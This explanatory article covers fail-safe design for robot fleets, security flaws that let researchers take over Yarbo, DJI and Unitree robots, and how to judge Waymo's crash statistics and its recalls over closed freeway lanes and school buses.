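No finished standard covers how legged robots at work should stop safely when a link, server or motor fails. According to BSI, the British standards body, the driverless-truck standard excludes robots that balance actively, and the industrial-robot standard doesn't cover the risks of moving around. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is in preparation, but makers can't yet claim to comply with it because it was still a committee draft under review by national bodies in mid-2026, according to ISO. Novanta, a parts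 maker taking part in the work, says it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before 2028.

The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes home robots and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, although a teleoperated humanoid falls just as hard. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather ranks instability as the first safety concern for humanoids and proposes measuring it separately from how a robot should behave when it loses balance. Buyers can already ask how hard a push the robot withstands and where it lands when it can't recover.

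### The fleet-wide stop command

If a software update makes cars run red lights, the operator needs to stop all of them quickly. But a command that halts every car where it stands would repeat what happened in Wuhan on a larger scale, and anyone who stole the right login could send it. A fleet-wide stop should therefore have several levels. The operator would first block new trips and updates, then park the cars in stages, and halt them immediately only when continuing to drive is more dangerous than blocking the roads.

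After a bad update, a car may have to rely on the faulty software to park. Each car therefore needs a simpler fallback program that can find the roadside and stop, and that the same update can't change. If its sensors still work, the car should also clear any level crossing or junction before it obeys a command to stop.

| Who can order the stop | Advantage | Drawback | Suitable power |
|---|---|---|---|
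| Central desk | Reaches every connected robot in seconds | One error or stolen login affects every city | Freeze trips and updates; order parking in stages; immediate halt only with two people's approval |
| Regional desk | Knows local roads and events; errors stay local | Slower against a fault in the whole fleet | Clear or park one area |
| Each robot, its user or someone nearby | Works without a link | Can't recognise a fleet-wide pattern | Immediate local stop |

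Dividing the authority to stop robots among regional desks makes recovery from each mistaken stop faster, though it doesn't reduce the average number of robots stopped by mistake. If a central desk wrongly halts 1,000 robots once every five years, the average is 200 robots a year. Ten regional desks with the same error rate would together make two mistakes a year, each halting 100 robots, which is also 200 a year. But the ten crews in the earlier example would need 50 hours to clear up after the central mistake and only five after a regional one. Regional desks are therefore the better default, with the central desk reserved for faults that spread with the software.

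Remote operators cannot stop a robot that has lost its link, so it should follow its lost-link rule and install nothing until it has checked in again. Restarting needs its own procedure, in which robots restart in small groups after someone has confirmed that the fault is gone.

### Breaking links and servers on purpose

An operator can find most of these weaknesses by deliberately causing the failures. Tests should begin in simulation and on a closed track, and motor and steering faults should be tested only there. Link and server tests can then move to quiet public roads with a safety driver in every car, and finally to one district at a quiet hour, with recovery crews waiting and the police informed. The pass marks below are starting points.

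| Failure caused on purpose | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Cut one robot's link for 10 seconds, 2 minutes and 30 minutes | It follows the specified step each time and never stops in a moving lane |
| Delay or replay old messages | It rejects every expired one |
| Switch off the main server while 100 robots are working | None stops in a moving lane; all are parked or finishing a trip within 5 minutes |
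| Switch off the server while passengers are aboard | Every SOS call reaches a person within 30 seconds, over a separate system |
| Blind one sensor, then all of them | It pulls aside after the first and brakes in a straight line after the second |
| Disable drive or steering on the track | It reaches the roadside if it still can, and otherwise brakes without leaving its lane |
| Cut the main power of a walking humanoid that is carrying a load | It lowers itself on reserve power, keeps hold of the load and stays inside the marked zone |
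| Send a fleet-wide halt from one stolen test login | No robot obeys without the second approval |
| Restore the server | Robots reconnect in groups, and none moves before its checks are complete |

One successful test is weak evidence that a fleet stops safely. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 lost links leave a car stopped in a traffic lane, a company needs 299 independent runs in which this never happens. Switching off the server once with 299 cars connected doesn't count as 299 independent runs, because all the cars go through the same outage. The company has to repeat the server test at different hours and in different districts, and again after each update that changes how the robots connect or stop.

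## Protecting the fleet's command path from takeover

An attacker who takes over a fleet's command path can do whatever the maker's staff can, and rarely needs to be nearby. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), attackers can exploit most of the robot flaws listed in a new database without touching the machine.

Researchers have demonstrated takeovers of DJI's Romo vacuums, Yarbo's mowers and Unitree's walking robots. The design of all three systems let someone with access to one robot or account gain access to many.

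### Give each robot its own identity

A fleet server needs a reliable way to tell robots apart, usually a *device certificate*. During manufacture, the robot generates a secret key inside a protected chip, and the maker signs a record that ties the matching public key to that robot. The secret key never leaves the chip, so a thief who copies the robot's software can't use it to impersonate the robot from another machine. A serial number can't do this job because it isn't secret.

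Yarbo sells a $5,000 tracked yard robot that mows, blows leaves and clears snow. Every one had the same password for root, the administrator account that controls everything on the robot's computer, according to *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026). Andreas Makris, the security researcher who found the fault, also found that owners couldn't fix it by changing the password, because the next update restored the old one.

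Yarbo's phone app contained another shared secret. *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes server credentials that were identical for all users and could be used to send commands to any robot. CISA credits a second researcher, Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec, with reporting the flaw, so the evidence doesn't come from Makris alone.

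Yarbo reset the root passwords in May 2026, and Yarbo (2026) reported in an interim notice that it had retired the shared credentials. According to its latest notice, each robot now uses its own certificate to obtain short-lived credentials, and the app relies on the owner's sign-in. Yarbo lists robot firmware 3.13.11 and app 3.18.6 as the versions with these changes, so owners can check whether they have them installed.

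### Restrict each credential to its own robot

The DJI case shows why identity is not enough. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. With the help of an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and obtained the token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. He could have watched live video, turned on microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes. (TechSpot gives a total of more than 10,000, which includes other connected DJI devices.)

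The servers confirmed that Azdoufal's token was valid but didn't check which vacuum it belonged to. To prevent this, servers should check every command against a list of who may do what to which robot, and refuse anything not on it. The same rule should cover staff. A support agent helping one customer needs access to that customer's robot for an hour, not to the whole fleet for as long as the agent has the job.

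Without this check, a credential stolen from one owner exposes every owner's robot. Suppose a fleet has 7,000 owners, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of having a credential stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 50% (1 − 0.9999^7,000). That theft would expose all 7,000 robots, or only one if each credential is restricted to its owner's robot. With 20,000 owners the chance rises to 86%, so without the check, each new sale increases the risk to existing customers.

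Other makers have had the same problem. An attacker with a certificate stolen from one Shark vacuum could run administrator commands on others in the same region of Amazon's cloud, according to *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026). Researchers found 14 flaws in the services of the mower maker Mammotion, some of which allowed remote control, according to *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026). Attackers could also have collected data on about 337,000 customer accounts.

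Besides issuing new passwords, Yarbo had to restrict who could send commands to each robot. NIST's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that one stolen credential could still give access to the fleet even after Yarbo removed the shared credentials from its app. Yarbo says in its latest notice that users and devices can now send commands only to robots they own or have permission to use.

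DJI has deployed a fix. In its review of the Romo, The Verge (2026) found that the main vulnerability appeared to be closed but that others remained. The vacuum already had three security certifications, including one to the European standard for connected consumer devices, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*. A buyer therefore can't assume that a certified robot will reject commands from another customer's account. This is the most important thing to test, and a tester with two robots and two accounts could do it in an hour.

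### Sign commands and updates

A *digital signature* is a number calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. A robot that checks signatures can reject a forged command even if an intruder controls the network that carries it.

The signature on a command has to cover the robot's identity, an expiry time and a counter that never repeats, as well as the instruction, so that an intruder can't redirect a genuine command to another robot or replay it later. The robot should also refuse any update older than the version it has, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

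Where the maker keeps the secret key matters as much as the mathematics. If the server that relays commands also signs them, an intruder who breaks into it can forge commands and send them to the robots. An owner's phone could sign movement commands instead, so that the server could relay them but not forge them. The update key is more dangerous because whoever holds it can replace the software on every robot, so the maker should keep it offline and require two people to use it. Robots may also outlast their signature method. Modern Robotics reports that large US technology companies are urging a move to stronger encryption after AI laboratories found new weaknesses, so a mower built to last ten years needs a way to change methods.

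Unitree's robots were open to takeover partly because they had no good way to tell who sent a message. On 20 September 2025, Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect the robots to Wi-Fi. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The robots shared built-in encryption keys and accepted anyone who had those keys as an authorised user. They also failed to validate the setup data, which let an intruder gain full control. A key shared by every robot can encrypt a message but can't prove who sent it. A safer design would accept setup messages only after someone presses a button on the robot and enters a code unique to it.

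The researchers warned that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over with no human help. They published only a demonstration that rebooted a robot, so this spread is a credible prediction but has not been observed. It would depend on how close together the robots are. Robots charging side by side in a depot are in range all night, while robots in scattered homes might never come within range of another. If each infected robot would infect five others before someone cleaned it, the owner would have to repair more than 80% of the fleet for the outbreak to die out.

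Unitree said on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. But on 27 August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a way to take full control of a G1 over Bluetooth without pairing or a password. According to Modern Robotics, the method worked on the G1 EDU, the version for researchers and developers, with firmware up to 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes this flaw and another, and reports that nobody had verified which firmware versions fix them. Until someone does, an owner should turn off Bluetooth where possible and keep the robots on an isolated network, as the robot security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised in 2025.

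### Close or disclose maintenance access

Yarbo's shared password was so dangerous because the company had also built a way to use it remotely. Each robot kept open a connection that engineers could use for repairs, and which gave full control of a bladed machine. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a notice from the group that helped Makris disclose the flaws, describes the connection as undocumented, impossible to switch off in the settings and unaffected by a factory reset.

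Yarbo first told Makris that his robot was "completely secure and under your exclusive control". After he published his findings, co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann confirmed the core ones and apologised. Yarbo temporarily disabled the connections (Yarbo, 2026) but wanted to keep a protected version, arguing that without one it would be slower to resolve safety and connection problems where nobody could inspect the robot in person.

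That is a fair reason to have remote maintenance, but not to leave it on permanently in every garden. Kohlmann accepted this within days. Hollister's *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (2026) reports his promise that the connection would exist only if the owner chose to install it, and then only for one session. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) praised the company's openness but criticised it for keeping the connection, apparently before the new promise was known. In later notices, Yarbo says it has shut down the old connection paths but doesn't mention the opt-in version.

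The repair also makes the promise harder to check, because owners will not receive their robot's new root password and so can't look inside for a connection that should have been removed. The maker is still right to lock the robot, but it should then let an independent tester inspect it. Kohlmann said that Makris might validate the changes. In *Yarbo's robot mower* (2 July 2026), Kaspersky judged it still unclear whether Yarbo had fixed everything.

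A manufacturer that keeps maintenance access should disclose it in the manual and let the owner turn it on at the robot. Each session should end automatically and leave a record the owner can read. Most repairs need only logs and settings, so a session should not be able to move the robot or start a tool unless someone standing beside the robot agrees.

Sources disagree on how many robots Yarbo exposed. Kaspersky and Fox News give about 6,000, a figure from Makris's written report. Hollister saw a map of about 5,400 in the United States and Europe and reports that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. TechSpot also gives about 11,000, with roughly 5,000 of them in the United States. The 6,000 figure may be an earlier count or cover fewer regions, but neither Kaspersky nor Fox News explains the difference. An insurer should use 11,000, since the fault was in every robot and that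 is the largest number anyone is known to have reached.

### Keep interlocks independent of the network

Makris also found that a remote command could release a Yarbo's emergency stop after someone had pressed it. The button therefore only signaled the software to stop the machine. On a safer mower, pressing the button physically breaks the blade motor's power circuit, and only a person at the machine can close it again, for example by twisting the button or turning a key.

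To see what else would stop the robot, Hollister lay down in its path in California while Makris steered it from Germany. They kept the blades still and ran the robot in reverse so that its tracks would reach him first. The 200-pound machine climbed onto his chest and pinned him before Makris moved it off.

In the test, nothing stopped the mower's tracks when it reversed into a person. Kaspersky concludes that the mower completely lacks hardwired safety features that respond to an obstacle, but the test doesn't support a claim that broad. It can't show whether lifting or tilting the mower would have cut power to a spinning blade. The failure to stop is still serious, because a robot of that weight can injure a child without its blades. Yarbo's three security notices describe passwords, permissions and connections in detail, but none mentions the emergency stop.

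No one was hurt in that test, and all three cases are known from researchers' work, not from attacks. As of 11 June 2026, CISA had received no reports of public exploitation of the Yarbo flaws it lists. DJI said it had found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data and attributed most of the unusual activity to researchers. The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because an intruder who uses a genuine shared password can look like a maintenance engineer in the logs. In 2024, however, attackers did take over Ecovacs home vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through their speakers.

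### Plan for revocation and recall

A maker should assume that someone will eventually steal a credential, and decide beforehand who can cancel it and how fast. Cancelling it on the server takes minutes and protects every robot at once, including those that have not installed an update. If robots share a credential, the maker can't cancel the thief's copy without also cutting off customers, which is another reason to give each robot its own.

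Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from a theft nobody has noticed. But a robot that can't renew its credential loses its connection, so if credentials expire very quickly, a fault in the renewal server disconnects the whole fleet. If credentials last 24 hours and robots renew them every 12, the fleet can tolerate a 12-hour failure of that server, and a stolen credential works for at most a day.

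Updates take time to reach every robot. Yarbo sensibly sent its new passwords to 1,000 machines first in case the update was faulty, but the others had to wait. It also had to ask owners to reconnect robots they had taken offline. A snowblower stored over the summer may miss months of fixes, so the server should give it only the missing updates until it has installed them.

If an intruder has already changed a robot's software, the maker can't rely on a remote update. Makris warned that malicious software on a Unitree robot could block new firmware without the user noticing. A technician may then have to reinstall the software by cable, and the robot needs a protected startup program that runs only signed software. If 20 technicians each made six visits a day, visiting 11,000 robots would take about 92 working days. During that time the maker needs a way to keep the robots from moving. For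 a mower, the simplest way is to ask owners to remove the battery or the blades.

### How the makers treated the researchers

The makers' handling of the reports affected how long their customers remained exposed.

| Maker | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| DJI | Says it found the flaw itself in late January 2026, before two researchers reported it | Confirmed that it had paid a researcher; Azdoufal shared an email promising him $30,000 |
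| Unitree | Heard from the researchers in May 2025 and stopped replying in July | Said nine days later that most fixes were complete |
| Yarbo | Had no security contact; customer support described the remote access as safe | Confirmed the findings the next day and opened a security contact |
| Shark | Received a report in March 2026 | Had not fixed the flaw by 17 July |

DJI's reward programme for reporting faults is nearly ten years old, and more than 300 researchers have used it. It did not prevent the fault, but it gave the people who found it an established way to report it.

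Hollister writes that Makris published without giving Yarbo time to fix the problem. According to AHA!, Makris first contacted the company on 12 April, 25 days before publication, while many researchers allow 90. Makris argued that owners needed a warning and that the company would not act without public pressure. The company's quick change of position supports his argument about public pressure. But he published the technical details while thousands of bladed robots were still open to attack. He could have warned owners immediately that the backdoor existed and held back the details until Yarbo had disabled it.

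A buyer can test a maker's attitude before buying by sending its security contact a simple question, such as how long it will supply updates. A maker that doesn't answer a customer within a week may be no quicker with a researcher. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also places legal duties on makers.)

### A buyer's checklist

Home users can ask these questions before they pay. A city or company buying hundreds of robots should write the answers into the contract.

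| Question for the maker | Evidence to accept |
|---|---|
| Does each robot have its own secret key? | A design document and an independent test of two robots |
| Can one account command another customer's robot? | A test with two accounts, repeated after each major server change |
| Does the robot verify commands and updates? | It rejects altered, expired, repeated and older ones in front of the tester |
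| Can someone nearby take control during setup? | Setup needs a button press and a code unique to the robot |
| Who can enter the robot for maintenance? | A complete list of channels, an off switch and a log the owner can read |
| Can anyone restart it remotely after an emergency stop? | A demonstration that nobody can, even with administrator access |
| How fast can the maker cancel a stolen credential? | A timed drill, with the number of robots it disconnected by mistake |
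| How long will security updates continue? | A date in the contract, at least as long as the robot's expected life |
| Where do researchers report flaws? | A published contact and a record of past fixes |

Fox News and Malwarebytes both advise owners to put a robot on a guest Wi-Fi network. This helps protect the laptops and cameras in the house from a hijacked robot, but it doesn't protect anyone from the robot itself, because commands sent through the maker's servers still reach it over the guest network.

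The hardware emergency stop deserves the most weight for any robot with a blade or a strong arm. Every other defence in the table depends on software, and a single mistake in shared software can defeat it on the whole fleet. A worn switch or a welded contact can disable a hardware interlock, but those faults don't spread over a network. Suppose an intruder controls 11,000 mowers and 1 in 10,000 has a defective stop circuit. The stop button would fail on about one of them. If the stop were in software, the intruder could override it on all 11,000.

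A stop button works only if someone can reach it, so a mower also needs switches that cut power to the blade when the mower tilts or is lifted, and a bumper that stops the tracks on contact. A hardware interlock can't keep an intruder from watching through the camera. The interlock also has to suit the machine. A humanoid falls if it loses power, so it needs a separate safety controller that limits the speed and force of its joints and accepts new software only by cable.

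The most important protection is a stop button that software cannot override, and the buyer can test this on delivery. With the blades removed and the stop button pressed, the maker's engineer tries to start the blade motor from the company's server with full administrator access. If the motor turns, the stop depends on software, and an intruder with the same access could also start the motor.

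## Judging whether a fleet is safe enough and whether a fix has worked

A buyer can test a stop button in an afternoon, but it takes millions of miles of driving to find out whether a fleet of cars hurts people less often than human drivers do. The company usually holds that data, so anyone who approves or insures the fleet has to work out how much they can conclude from a published safety claim.

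### How to read a crash comparison

Waymo has published by far the most data. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction, and in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The injury-crash figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo had about 185, or 3.8 per million miles against 0.7.

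An assessor should first ask which events the company counted. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, found 736 public-road crashes between 2021 and 2024 in which a company's automation was engaged. It estimated that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Comparing all 736 with human police reports would therefore make the cars' crash rate look nearly five times as high as it should.

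Waymo counts only "rider-only" miles, with no human driver in the car, so a safety driver's quick reactions can't improve the result. But those miles do include remote assistance. The 82% therefore describes the cars and their remote agents together, and it might not hold if a company cut its remote staff in half.

Waymo says the human benchmark covers only surface streets, so the comparison gives no evidence about freeways. IIHS president David Harkey points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Including such drivers in the benchmark is fair if robotaxis replace trips by the average driver, but it sets a low standard if robotaxis mostly replace sober taxi drivers.

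A cumulative figure also mixes results from many software versions. An earlier Waymo update, at 170 million miles, reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. If the human rate is the same in both updates, Waymo's serious crashes were proportional to 0.08 × 170 = 13.6 then and 0.05 × 270 = 13.5 now. That would mean the cars had almost no serious crashes in the latest 100 million miles. The cars may have improved that much, or Waymo may have changed the benchmark or the mix of cities. Separate results for each software version would settle which explanation is right.

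### Independent support and the main criticisms

IIHS found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is very close to this. The 68% figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes, compared with about 200 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Its 95% range, accounting only for chance, is roughly 59% to 75%.

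The results varied by city. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had only recently started there and the sample was small. A regulator in a new city should not assume that the reduction there will match the one in Phoenix.

IIHS did its own analysis but used the companies' crash reports and Waymo's mileage figures. An audit would show whether the mileage figures are accurate. The study also ends in 2024, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public and before most of its growth.

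Another criticism concerns unreported crashes. IIHS estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for that multiplies the human rate by 1.5. If Waymo's benchmark includes this correction, removing it lowers the 82% reduction to 73%. A second objection is that robotaxis drive empty between passengers, which private cars rarely do. If 40% of their miles were empty, the reduction per mile with passengers would be 70%. Making both changes still leaves a reduction of 55%, so even together, the objections don't overturn the result for surface streets.

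### Why Tesla and Zoox have no comparable rate

Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but the other companies do not, so according to IIHS it is impossible to know how often those companies' vehicles crash. The study attributes ten police-reportable crashes to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. That would be two and a half times the human rate of about 4 per million miles if Zoox had driven 1 million miles, but a quarter of the human rate if it had driven 10 million.

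Tesla's record is even harder to interpret because some of its robotaxis carried a safety monitor, who might have prevented crashes that the software would otherwise have had. An assessor can't use the crash rate of private Teslas running Full Self-Driving instead, because a human driver supervises those cars throughout. Tesla's known record is a list of individual crashes, including the five under remote control.

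Trends in the federal data can mislead too. Until the reporting rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes, such as a car catching its underside on a car park ramp. A company's reported crashes could therefore have fallen that year without any improvement in its driving.

### The rule of three

Deaths are too rare for an ordinary comparison of rates, but a record of no deaths still puts an upper limit on a fleet's death rate. If deaths occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in *n* miles therefore has, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3/*n* (the *rule of three*).

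The US rate in 2024 was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death to show that it does better. (The national rate has been falling, and at 1.1 the requirement rises to 273 million.) If deaths do occur, a larger number replaces the three:

| Deaths so far | Number in place of 3 | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million | Time at 4 million miles a week |
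|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 250 million | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 4.74 | 395 million | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 6.30 | 525 million | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 7.75 | 646 million | 3.1 years |

Waymo's 270 million miles would pass the first row, but its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, and at least one was fatal. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. If crashes count regardless of fault, Waymo needs at least 395 million miles. An assessor who leaves out such crashes must also leave out those in which human drivers were hit while stopped. The national rate is a rough standard in any case, because it includes rural roads and freeways, and because it counts deaths, whereas a crash record counts the vehicles involved.

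Each major update makes a fleet's older miles weaker evidence of its current safety. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, 50 million on each of five software versions. The current version's record alone is consistent with a rate of up to 6 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the human rate. Discarding all the older miles is too strict if the update changed only how the car parks. An assessor who gave them half weight would have 150 million effective miles and an upper limit of 2 deaths per 100 million. The right weight is a matter of judgement, so the company should explain what it changed and what it left alone.

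A regulator can detect a bad update from injury crashes within a month or so, even though it would need years to judge the effect on deaths, because injury crashes are more common. At 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and 4 million miles a week, Waymo would expect about 11 in four weeks. An update that doubled the rate would produce about 22, a total that would rarely occur by chance at the old rate.

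### A repair that did not hold: freeway construction zones

The same arithmetic applies when a company has to show that it has fixed a known fault. Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes show how easily a fix can seem complete when it isn't.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
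| 16–29 June | Waymo updates its driverless cars, recalls 3,871 of them and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more events in closed lanes; Waymo issues another update on the last day |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a coned-off closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo announces a pause on freeways nationwide |
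| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and NHTSA published, describes at least two faults in the spring events. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs. In the Bay Area, the software prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of the work zone, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that there were no injuries or collisions.

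The NHTSA version of 17 June described planned software improvements in general terms. According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software was meant to recognise work zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down inside them. Waymo had also made it easier for remote assistance to help a car that entered one. Neither version includes a test result. On 29 July, Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described the return to freeways as under way.

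The second recall covers the autumn events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it applies to both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, apparently the whole fleet. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Cars drove into another closed freeway lane three days later.

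Eight events in 37 days is about one every four or five days. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed two weeks without an event, at the same level of freeway driving, to show any improvement, and four and a half months to show a tenfold improvement. The event on 9 November proves that the fix was incomplete, but it is weaker evidence about the rate. The chance of at least one event within three days was about 48% at the old rate and would have been 6% after a tenfold improvement.

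These calculations assume that events are independent, but the spring events clearly were not. Thirteen cars failed on three dates, seven of them on one day. Because identical cars tend to fail together, a test has to cover many different closures. To show that cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need to test about 3,000 varied closures without an entry. It could replay most of them in simulation and stage the rest on a track, but it should also check that the simulation reproduces known failures.

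On 10 November, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The next day the California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving in the state, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers both the deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

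Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to freeways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. At the end of November it still had no final software fix, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

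Keeping cars away from a hazard is usually the most reliable interim fix, because the software doesn't have to get better at anything. But the company has to know where the hazard is, and a flood is much harder to mark on a map than a freeway. After cars drove onto flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, according to NHTSA. In November, cars still got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco.

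Waymo filed the other November recall after a collision involving one of its cars. The car had followed an officer's hand signals at a junction until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the update meant to fix this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall. An assessor should treat the update as untested until the cars have encountered many officers hidden from view by passing vehicles.

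### School buses: most violations came after the fix

NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo's behaviour near school buses in October 2025, after video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. Because the fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had very probably happened before. The inference is sound, because if a bystander happens to film one failure by a fleet that drives that much, there are likely to be others that nobody filmed.

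Waymo recalled the software on 10 December 2025. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo told the regulator that every affected car had the fix by 17 November. But Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo believed updates had solved the problem, according to Wessling, a reporter for The Robot Report. The NTSB is investigating further cases in Austin from 12 and 14 January 2026.

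On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. The review covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The later incidents show that the update left part of the problem in place, but not that it made the cars worse or achieved nothing. Suppose a fleet illegally passed 20 buses in 20 million miles before a fix and 30 in 200 million miles after it. Most of the violations came after the fix, yet the rate fell by 85%. NHTSA has not published the number of incidents or the miles driven before and after the update, so outsiders can't calculate how Waymo's rate changed.

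*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the small blog Bot Mutiny, relays Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. That is also weak evidence, because few school buses run in summer and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it. A more useful measure would divide violations by the number of times a Waymo car met a bus that was loading children. Waymo's cars record video, so the company could count those encounters and have an auditor check a sample.

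Any test of a repair must also include the remote staff. In the Austin case of 12 January, a car correctly stopped, but a remote agent's wrong answer let it proceed. A test of the software alone would have passed that car.

### What crash rates leave out

The 24 closed-lane events of 2026 caused no collisions, so they don't count toward Waymo's crash rate. A car that delays an ambulance doesn't count either, though the patient may die. A company could therefore have an excellent crash record even if only luck has kept its cars from hitting road workers. Events without a collision can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

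A safety case is supposed to cover these hazards. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain and calls for an independent assessor to look for gaps in it. The standard doesn't set an acceptable crash rate, but it says the company should choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that would reveal a false claim in the safety case once the fleet is in use.

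For freeway closures, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence before launch | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet server knows about planned closures | Comparison with the road agency's list each night | A car enters a ramp on the list |
| The car recognises cones and closure signs | Thousands of varied closures in simulation, and some on a track | A car drives past them |
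| The car stays out even when it has to avoid another hazard | Tests that combine a closure with debris or a slow vehicle | A car goes between the cones to avoid something else |
| A car that gets in leaves safely | Track tests with dummies in place of workers | A car keeps driving at speed among workers |

The April events would have refuted the first claim, the second or both, and the May events would have refuted the second or third. A company that followed the method would then have withdrawn the freeway part of its case until it had new evidence. To its credit, Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events. The public can't see what evidence it relied on when it returned to freeways in June.

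The weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it. A skilled writer can make a thin argument look thorough, and a hazard that nobody thought of will not appear. An assessor should therefore try to refute the claims and give more weight to indicators with a threshold fixed in advance. For example, a commitment to leave the freeway after one confirmed entry into a work zone at speed can be enforced, whereas a commitment to "monitor work-zone performance" requires very little of the company.

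### Home robots and humanoids

Nobody can calculate an injury rate for home robots or humanoids, because there are no reliable public figures for how long they operate. Makers announce orders, factory capacity and sometimes deliveries, but these don't show how many hours a mower's blade turned or how long a humanoid moved near people. There is also no central count of injuries like the one federal reports provide for robotaxi crashes.

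Suppose a maker did publish its hours, and 1,000 humanoids each worked two hours a day for a year without a reported injury. That is 730,000 hours, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4 injuries per million hours. If customers reported only half of all injuries, the limit would double to about 8. The maker would still lack a human benchmark, since no one records how often people unloading a dishwasher hurt somebody else in the room. The hours would also have to be split between the autonomy software and remote operators, because careful operators could make the software look safer than it is.

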